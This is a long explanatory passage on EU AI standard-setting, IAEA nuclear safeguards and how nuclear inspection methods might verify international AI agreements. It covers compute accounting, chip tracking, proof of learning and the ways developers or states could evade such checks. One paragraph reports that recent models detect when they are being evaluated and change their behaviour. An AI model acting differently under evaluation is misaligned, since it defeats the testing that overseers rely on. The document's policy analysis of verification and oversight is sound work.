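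In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the whole system. It wants to set clearer deadlines, clarify when it may use common specifications, and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even four years would have been too slow for the AI Act, because standards requested in May 2023 would have arrived in May 2027.

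### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, compiled its own. Of the 143 people it counted, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

The count is useful but limited. The group behind it opposes corporate influence on EU policy, and "consultancy" could cover very different interests. The count also doesn't show how anyone voted, since national bodies hold the votes. It is still hard to dismiss, because the standards bodies could easily correct any errors by publishing a list.

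CEN and CENELEC defend the process as open. They say that all national members and stakeholders can take part in the Enquiry, and that this ensures "full transparency and inclusiveness". They can also point to ANEC, a consumer organisation whose experts worked on EN 18286 from the start. EU law requires standards bodies to help such organisations take part, and the EU funds some of them. But the Enquiry comes after a working group has written the text, and, as at ISO, large companies can afford to send more people to working groups.

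The Commission gave a similar answer when the campaigners asked about the missing minutes and member lists. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is part of a mandatory code of conduct and that participants are reminded of it at the start of each meeting. Outsiders still cannot find out who attended the meetings.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work on AI more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission had cited EN 18286 more than a month before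 her request. The request could still affect the drafts on bias and human oversight.

Membership matters more for AI than for many other products. Engineers can measure how much nickel a zip releases, and doctors can advise on how much is harmful. But whether a 7% lower chance of an interview is an "acceptable" risk to someone's right to equal treatment is largely a political question. The standards could leave out such judgements and specify only how companies measure and document the risk. The courts and authorities would then decide what is acceptable, but companies would lose some of the certainty they want from a standard.

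### Standards as part of EU law

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them and compliance is voluntary. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin and sued its stone supplier after stone under the floors swelled and damaged the building. The dispute partly concerned a European standard for crushed stone. The court held that it could interpret the standard because the Commission had requested and cited it, and because following it had legal effects. By the same reasoning, a national court could ask the Court of Justice to interpret a clause of EN 18286.

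That created a problem, because people normally have to pay to read standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four standards on toys and on nickel in consumer products. The Commission refused, citing copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024 because it found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024).

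The judgment lets people request cited standards from the Commission, but it did not abolish copyright or require the standards bodies to publish their texts online for free. National bodies still sell them. A rejected job applicant who asks the Commission for a copy of EN 18286 has to wait for an answer, even though the company that rejected her can buy and download it the same day.

Releasing standards that reuse international texts is more contentious. ISO and IEC went to the EU's General Court in late 2024 to challenge the Commission's release of European standards that contain their material. The dispute could affect AI standards, because JTC 21 plans to adopt an ISO/IEC standard on logging. EN 18286 should be easier to release because JTC 21 wrote it in Europe.

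## The IAEA: how nuclear inspection works

The IAEA has no mandate to regulate AI, but it has spent decades inspecting nuclear plants that governments would rather keep private. Its inspectors detected a false declaration by North Korea, missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq and have lost nearly all access in Iran.

### Promotion, inspection and government

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in 1953. States approved its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957. Countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology and, in return, accept checks that they were not using it for weapons.

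The agency still does both jobs. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) describes laboratories near Vienna that breed new banana varieties and sterilise mosquitoes with radiation. This kind of help gives a country with no interest in weapons a reason to join. It also means that the agency judges whether the countries it helps are misusing the technology it promotes.

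All 180 member states meet once a year at the General Conference, which approves the budget and elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. The Board can decide by a simple majority that a state has breached its obligations, and no country has a veto. The director general, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, has led the staff of about 2,500 since 2019.

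The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that, by Grossi's figures, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year and carried out checks at over 1,400 facilities and other sites. Staff told Di Sario that the agency's funding has fallen in real terms because budgets have stayed flat while prices rose.

### What a state declares

Inspectors' rights come from an agreement between the IAEA and each state. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have offered only selected facilities for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept checks on particular items.

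The agency concluded that the items it safeguarded in India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024 remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion does not cover the three countries' weapons programmes.

A state with a full agreement declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is and how the plants that handle it work. Inspectors compare each plant's declared design with the building itself, because an undeclared pipe could carry material around the point where the operator measures it.

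A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Suppose a state declares 100 kg of plutonium at one plant and has exactly 100 kg there, but also runs a secret plant. Its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the declared plant and measuring. Completeness is much harder to check because the state hasn't told them where else to look.

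### The accounting formula

At the end of each accounting period, usually about a year, the operator of a plant takes stock and calculates how much material is missing:

**Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

At a power reactor the answer should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, handles liquids and powders that staff have to measure. Suppose such a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but staff measure 592 kg:

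500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 592 = 8 kg

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear weapon. The missing 8 kg could have been stolen, or it could be a measurement error. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for this kind of plant, which for 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The example is realistic because Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

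The glossary's 1% is a standard deviation, so even without any theft, about a third of annual results would be more than 80 kg away from zero. If inspectors investigated only results above 132 kg, they would have a false alarm in about 5% of years. A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an investigation from 5% to only about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 weapons, for the chance to reach 95%.

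Operators can draw up accounts more often, so that each covers less plutonium. This helps against a sudden large theft and against random errors. It helps less if the instruments are always wrong in the same direction, because that error adds up from month to month. A patient thief could hide small thefts behind it. A dishonest operator could also make the accounts balance by overstating the plutonium in its waste. Accounting is the basis of safeguards, but accounting alone cannot rule out a theft at a large plant.

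### Seals, cameras and inspections

After inspectors measure a container, they can seal it so that they do not have to measure it again on every visit. Some seals are single-use and have a unique pattern that inspectors check for tampering. Others send light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of every opening. Cameras cover storage areas and doorways between visits, and some equipment sends its data to the agency.

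A worker may damage a seal by accident, so a broken seal does not prove theft, but inspectors then have to measure the contents again. Seals and cameras thus limit how much material the agency has to remeasure.

On a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers and measure radiation. They also send small samples to the agency's laboratories outside Vienna. They have to check for substituted material as well as missing material, since a state could replace a fuel assembly with a dummy or borrow material from another plant for the inspection.

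How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The glossary's estimates of that time assume that the necessary factories already exist and work.

| Material | Amount treated as enough for one weapon | Time needed to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
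| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and the IAEA's glossary defines highly enriched uranium as containing 20% or more. An annual visit might be enough for fresh fuel at a power station, but it would come far too late for a store of plutonium metal.

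### Looking for undeclared work

Nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4% and a cloth picks up particles enriched to 60%, the state has to explain them. The particles might have arrived on second-hand equipment, so inspectors investigate further before drawing a conclusion. Inspectors also wipe their own hands and clothes before they begin, in case they have brought particles from another site.

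Inspectors can use a cloth only in places they can enter. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997 as a model for separate agreements with states, widens their access. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of equipment such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already visiting a site, the notice for its other buildings can be as short as two hours.

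More than 140 states have a protocol in force. The others have not agreed to these rights, and even a protocol does not let inspectors search whichever building they want, whenever they want.

### From a conclusion to the Security Council

Each year the agency reviews everything it knows about a state, including inspection results, satellite images and trade data. If the state has both a full agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency finds no sign of theft or secret work, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Otherwise it can at most conclude this about the material the state declared.

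In an older count from Hiroshima for Peace, 72 states received the full conclusion and 105 received the narrower one, which does not mean that they were hiding anything. The agency was still assessing whether 60 of those 105 had undeclared material, and the other 45 had no protocol in force.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can call on the state to correct the breach, and it reports non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. The Board cannot impose a fine or send inspectors in by force. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

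### Iraq and the reform of the 1990s

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections had not covered.

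The inspectors had checked mainly whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and the secret programme was missing from it. In 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, to help it also check whether declarations were complete. It could introduce some measures under existing agreements, but others needed new legal rights, which led to the Additional Protocol.

The agency was later right about Iraq, but its finding did not prevent the invasion. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and searches afterwards found no such programme.

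### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The government declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Samples from its laboratory pointed to several operations over a number of years, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared.

The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that North Korea stored nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. A deal with the United States the following year froze North Korea's plutonium programme under the agency's supervision, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and the country expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

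In this case the technical methods worked within months. Governments then spent a decade failing to find a combination of threats and rewards that would stop the programme, and better measurements would not have solved that problem.

### Iran

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building two undeclared nuclear sites. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that July that Iran stop enriching uranium, imposed sanctions in December and tightened them until 2010, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

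A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% and gave inspectors more access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons designers want. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in 2016 without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021.

The agency was also trying to find out why samples from sites that Iran had never declared contained uranium. On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate with this inquiry was non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

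An IAEA report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what happened next. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement in November. By then inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had spared, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026.

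On 14 September 2026 Grossi told the General Conference that the agency had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from an inspection of the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA’s Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month. In November Grossi confirmed that Bushehr was still the only place in Iran the agency was inspecting, as Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año* reports.

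The agency's greatest concern is uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* puts the stock before the strikes at 440.9 kg, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. At 25 kg per weapon, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot verify this.

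The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Russia and China are permanent members of the Council and can block new sanctions, so the report may have little practical effect.

In October Grossi told the Council that remote monitoring had found no sign that Iran was rebuilding the damaged plants, but that "nothing replaces access to the facilities", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium*. In November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use. It did not find that Iran had diverted the uranium, but the longer inspectors stay away,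 the harder it will be for Iran to prove that it has not.

Iran argues that it cannot safely prepare information about damaged sites during a war. Its deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not visit those sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Grossi replies that no state may suspend its legal obligations on its own. He is right about the law, but Iran's fear is understandable, because a list of where its remaining uranium is would also help anyone planning another strike. Safeguards depend on states believing that openness makes them safer, and attacks on inspected plants weaken that belief.

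Cooperation can still resolve old cases. In September Grossi said the agency had settled its open questions about Syria's nuclear work under the deposed Assad government, and he credited Syria's transparency, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026).

These cases probably make the agency's record look worse than it is. When a government decides against a secret programme because it expects inspectors to find it, the decision does not make the news, and nobody can count how often this has happened.

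### What the IAEA does with AI

The agency uses AI to help its inspectors. A surveillance camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 26,000 pictures in three months, and almost all show an empty room. Software can pick out the few in which something moves, so an inspector can spend time on those.

In January 2025 the agency invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss such uses. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the workshop's report, says AI already helps staff review surveillance footage and find relevant public information. It suggests further work on spotting unexpected movements of nuclear material and on predicting when a camera will fail. For many tasks it recommends small models built for one purpose, because staff can more easily understand and test them.

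The workshop report rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state, partly because language models can produce convincing false answers. Models have improved greatly since January 2025, but better accuracy would not solve the whole problem. A conclusion about a state can lead to sanctions, so the agency has to be able to explain its reasoning to a government that disputes the conclusion. The report also warns that AI could help states produce nuclear material and that deepfakes could mislead analysts.

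The agency's work promoting nuclear power has brought it closer to AI companies. In December 2025 it held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. The 252 organisations that registered included 29 regulators, 23 nuclear operators and 13 AI and technology companies, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Much of the discussion was about electricity. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's supply in 2024, and the International Energy Agency, a separate body, expects that share to double by 2030. Under the slogan "Atoms for Algorithms", Grossi promoted small reactors as a way to power data centres.

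He also listed ways AI can help the nuclear industry, such as predicting equipment failures, designing reactors and simulating accidents. Three months earlier, the agency had covered this subject in more detail in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which advises plant operators and regulators on data quality, risk assessment, human factors and how to explain a system's outputs. For example, if software predicts that a cooling pump will last another six months, the operator needs to know what data the prediction is based on before postponing a repair.

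The guidance is not binding. It gives experts' opinions and is not presented as the consensus of all member states. National regulators decide what a nuclear plant may use. The guidance covers AI inside nuclear plants, so it does not apply to a company training a frontier model in a data centre, even if a reactor powers the data centre.

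## Could nuclear inspection methods be used on AI?

IAEA inspectors start with a state's declaration, measure what it covers, and then look for what it left out. Inspectors for an AI agreement could follow the same steps, although what they would measure is less clear.

### What inspectors might check

An agreement could limit the size of training runs, so inspectors would have to work out how much computing power a developer had used. It could restrict where advanced chips may go, or what a data centre may do with them, for example by letting a company run its existing models but not train larger ones. It could also require every model to pass safety tests before release, so inspectors would have to check that the developer ran the tests honestly and on the same model it released.

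Limits on training compute are the easiest of these rules to write. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses them as a substitute for a better rule, which would require developers to get international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that their system is safe. Researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to make that rule precise.

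Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, adapted an IAEA framework and reduced the job to four questions:

- Did the developer do the computing it declared, in the way it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do large jobs that nobody declared?
- Does anyone have a large undeclared data centre, or enough undeclared chips spread over smaller sites?

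They consider only work on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

A violator has to get past only one of these checks. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration or a secret job in a known data centre, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one, so its chance of getting caught would be about 20%, and better sensors in the known data centres would not raise it.

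### Krawec's study of 24 IAEA tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for two AI counterparts to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states, one for model development and one for compute. The tools cover what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and information from elsewhere, such as news reports. She then asked how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how long it would take. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

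One of the three tools she discusses in detail is the IAEA's open-source database, which she rates as highly feasible for AI. The database gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. A research group could build an AI version from model announcements, patents and chip shipments without anyone's permission.

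Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, or report every month instead of every year. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incidents and the results of outside audits. Krawec gives a low rating to inventory lists, in which a plant itemises all its nuclear material. An AI company could list its hardware in the same way, but no international body can make it do so.

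These ratings depend more on consent than on engineering. A company already knows which chips it owns, so an inventory would be simple to write, but it would require consent. The database is the most feasible tool because it needs no consent. It also gives the weakest evidence, since a government would not disclose a secret training run in public sources such as press releases. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not the result of trials.

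Many IAEA tools measure radiation or nuclear material, so they have no direct use on software. The table pairs the main nuclear methods with their closest AI counterparts. It combines Krawec's ratings, the analysis by Baker and colleagues, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware methods by readiness.

| Nuclear method | Nearest AI counterpart | Readiness |
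|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Database of model releases, patents and chip shipments | Researchers could build it now |
| Inventory of nuclear material | List of the hardware in each data centre | Easy to write, but nobody can require it internationally |
| Checks on a plant's design | Checks for hidden rooms during construction | Possible with existing methods |
| Cameras | Cameras in server halls | Already common |
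| Inspections | Visits to data centres | No new technology needed |
| Seals | Tamper-evident server cases and digital fingerprints of software | Fingerprints exist; suitable cases need development |
| Measuring material | Estimating computation from power use and other signals | Rough estimates now; precise ones need research |
| Particle samples | None | Does not apply |

### Declarations, seals, cameras and short-notice visits

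An AI company's declaration would have two parts. The first would list its hardware, and the company could submit this list in confidence, as states do with the IAEA. The second would describe how the company used that hardware. Baker and colleagues would include the model's weights, training data and code, because inspectors need them to check everything else.

An honest company could still get the second part wrong if its agents had run jobs it did not know about. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, proposes a jointly run secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. If the secretariat found signs of a violation, it would ask to visit.

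Seals suit nuclear material because much of it sits in storage. IAEA inspectors checked about 27,900 seals in 2021. Servers have to keep running and exchanging data, so a seal on the case can show that nobody has replaced the chips but not what the chips have computed.

A hash function can serve as a seal for software. It turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes hashing as a way to check after an inspection that a system still runs the approved code. Inspectors could also hash a model's weights when it passes its tests and compare the result with a hash of the model on sale. But a dishonest company could send them the hash of the approved model while running another one, so the hash is useful only if it comes from hardware that the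 company cannot secretly alter.

Ansari argues that this hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. For a company, tampering should cost more than obeying the rules. A government can afford that, so its tampering should leave marks that inspectors can find later. Even a government could hardly open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari worries more about a flaw that someone adds at the design stage or in the factory, which would reach every chip in the production run.

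The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021. In a data centre, cameras could show someone removing a rack of servers or interfering with a sensor, but not what the servers are computing, because a rack looks the same whether it is training a banned model or forecasting the weather. Baker and colleagues therefore treat cameras as a supplement, used to protect other equipment.

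Ansari rates physical inspections as usable now. On a short-notice visit, inspectors could count chips, examine seals and collect records. The IAEA sometimes gives two hours' notice. Nobody could discreetly remove 10,000 chips in that time, but an operator could stop a running program in seconds.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage applies the nuclear concept of "breakout time", the time a state would need to go from permitted work to a weapon. He thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others might take months. A surprise inspection is fast enough for a training run that lasts a month. He suggests that AI auditors could keep watch between inspections. Governments would then have to agree on whose auditor to trust.

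### Counting the computation in a training run

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer's chips average 40% of their maximum speed during a training run, and this puts the run's total computation just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their maximum speed, but the 40% is harder to check. If the developer claims 38%, the total falls to 9.8 × 10^24, below the threshold.

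Baker and colleagues describe how sensors could test that claim by comparing a chip's power use with what the declared job should need. If the chips use more power or take longer than the job should require, the data centre may also be running something else.

Such estimates have a margin of error, which causes the same difficulty as at a large plutonium plant. If the estimate for these 10,000 chips could be wrong by 5%, an undeclared job of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP could go unnoticed each month. With 200,000 chips, the same 5% is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide the whole training run from the example. Baker and colleagues say that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. They accept that sensors work best where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing does not matter.

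Even a perfect count could miss a training run that the developer has split up. If two cloud companies each host half, each sees 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP and may have nothing to report. The halves still have to exchange results to produce one model, which used to require very fast connections. According to Ansari, start-ups have now trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the growing size of frontier models. Regulators could add up each customer's use across all cloud companies, but the companies would have to share customer information.

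Hidden chips cause a different error. If the developer declares only 9,000 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors calculate 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and again find nothing wrong. To prevent this, an agreement could track chips from the factory onwards. Ansari notes that three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated production of the most advanced chips in 2023, so a register could start with only a few companies. It would also have to cover chips already sold. It would depend on governments because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, states, not the IAEA, apply export controls.

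Inspectors could check a registered chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 km in a hundredth of a second. If a chip answers a server's coded message within that time, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Timing replies to servers in several places narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The method can locate only chips that reply, so inspectors would still need to visit if a chip went silent.

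Better training methods make counting computation less reliable, even if nobody cheats. If a new method produced an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the 30-day run in the example would take 10 days and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. The IAEA doesn't have this problem with plutonium, because better software doesn't make 8 kg, enough for one weapon, enough for three. Developers can also adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original computation. For the model from the 30-day run, 1% would take the same chips about seven hours.

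A lower threshold would help for a while, but would eventually cover universities and ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues don't expect any limit to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six "layers". Any one layer, if complete, should be enough to answer all four of their questions.

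| Layer | What could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and model that a chip used | Existing chips are probably not secure enough |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that does not fit the declared job | Complete coverage needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Chips that use more power or take longer than the declared job requires | Margins of error can hide smaller jobs |
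| Whistleblower programmes | A report from an employee | A violator may need only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages or hacked computers | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The first three layers are not enough to deal with hidden data centres. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval, so a secret data centre would soon become useless. Alternatively, inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory to destruction.

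The layers are more useful together because they fail for different reasons. If a government altered its chips to produce false records, the separate power sensors would still show the extra work, and the engineers who altered the chips could become whistleblowers. If three layers worked independently and each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would detect it. The true figure would be lower if the same trick defeated two layers at once.

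Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. So many people would struggle to keep a secret. But a government could put a small, closely watched team on a secret project, and teams may shrink as AI does more of the engineering. An agreement could give staff regular private meetings with inspectors, though this will do little to help staff whose families live under the government they would be reporting.

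Sensors and taps will take longer. Accurate estimates might need a device for every chip, or millions in total. Using one device per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

The features inside chips are the furthest from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work started at the end of 2026, they would be in place by mid-2032 at the earliest. Replacing older chips would speed this up, but Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

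Ansari finds that, of the 20 hardware methods, those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Delay in developing them matters because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. If China or others learn to make their own, it will be harder to get the new features into every chip.

Baker and colleagues say they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. They consulted 18 experts, but the paper has not had formal peer review, and engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against attack. Intelligence agencies would try much harder to defeat the devices than the people who proposed them would.

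### Why chips are not like uranium

An inspector who finds particles of uranium enriched to 60% learns something definite about how close a state is to a weapon. No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model. Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they cannot prove that it is unable to, because a user may find a better way of asking or connect the model to new tools.

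Unlike the enrichment of a fuel rod, a model's behaviour can also change when it is being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. In his view, full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem.

Supporters of compute-based agreements reply that AI depends on physical things. A large data centre takes up land, uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. Some checks don't need the owner's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* puts these in a separate category called national technical means, and satellite images are the usual example.

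The reply works for rules about how many chips a country has and where they are. It works less well for rules about what the chips do, because chips that train AI can also run climate simulations. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but Ansari warns that nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work. The reply hardly helps with rules about what a model can do. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so governments could verify a limit on it and still misjudge how much safer it made them.

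Another difference is that nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, while a finished computation leaves evidence only if someone recorded it at the time.

Developers could create such a record through "proof of learning". During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and notes which data it used between saves. Inspectors later pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights and check that the result approximately matches the next saved version.

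Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. For the 30-day run above, this would take 1,000 chips 18 days. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake intervals that pass, so inspectors would need further tests. The method also checks only the runs the developer declared. Unlike a count of chips, though, it ties a particular model to particular data and code, and inspectors could use it to enforce a ban on certain training data.

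### Trade secrets, military secrets and copies

An AI company's most valuable property is a set of files, the weights of its models. An inspector with access to them could leave with a copy of the product, which is not possible with a nuclear reactor.

"Confidential computing" is one proposed answer. The developer supplies the model and the inspectors supply the tests, both encrypted. Each side examines the program that will combine them in advance. The chip then runs the program and releases only the result, which might be a single "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

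The chips themselves are the weak point. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest combining simple devices used only for verification with a data centre that both sides have checked. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors control the computers and the developer controls what leaves the building. This is slower than testing on the developer's own chips, but neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

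Governments also worry that a sensor from a rival country might spy on a data centre or damage it, and that a list of data centres could help someone plan an attack. Iran gives the same reason for not reporting on its bombed nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides publish and examine the designs of all sensors, keep the sensors off the internet and take some apart at random. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each country already had good reason to think the other knew.

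Governments would find it much harder to accept chips that stop working without outside approval. The IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors, and few governments would let a foreign body switch off their data centres. One proposal would require several governments to consent before a data centre could be switched off, but nobody has worked out the details. An agreement could instead exempt military data centres, but a government could then use them to break the rules.

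Copying is the hardest of these problems because the accounting formula can't detect it. Inspectors can in principle measure the loss when someone steals plutonium, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

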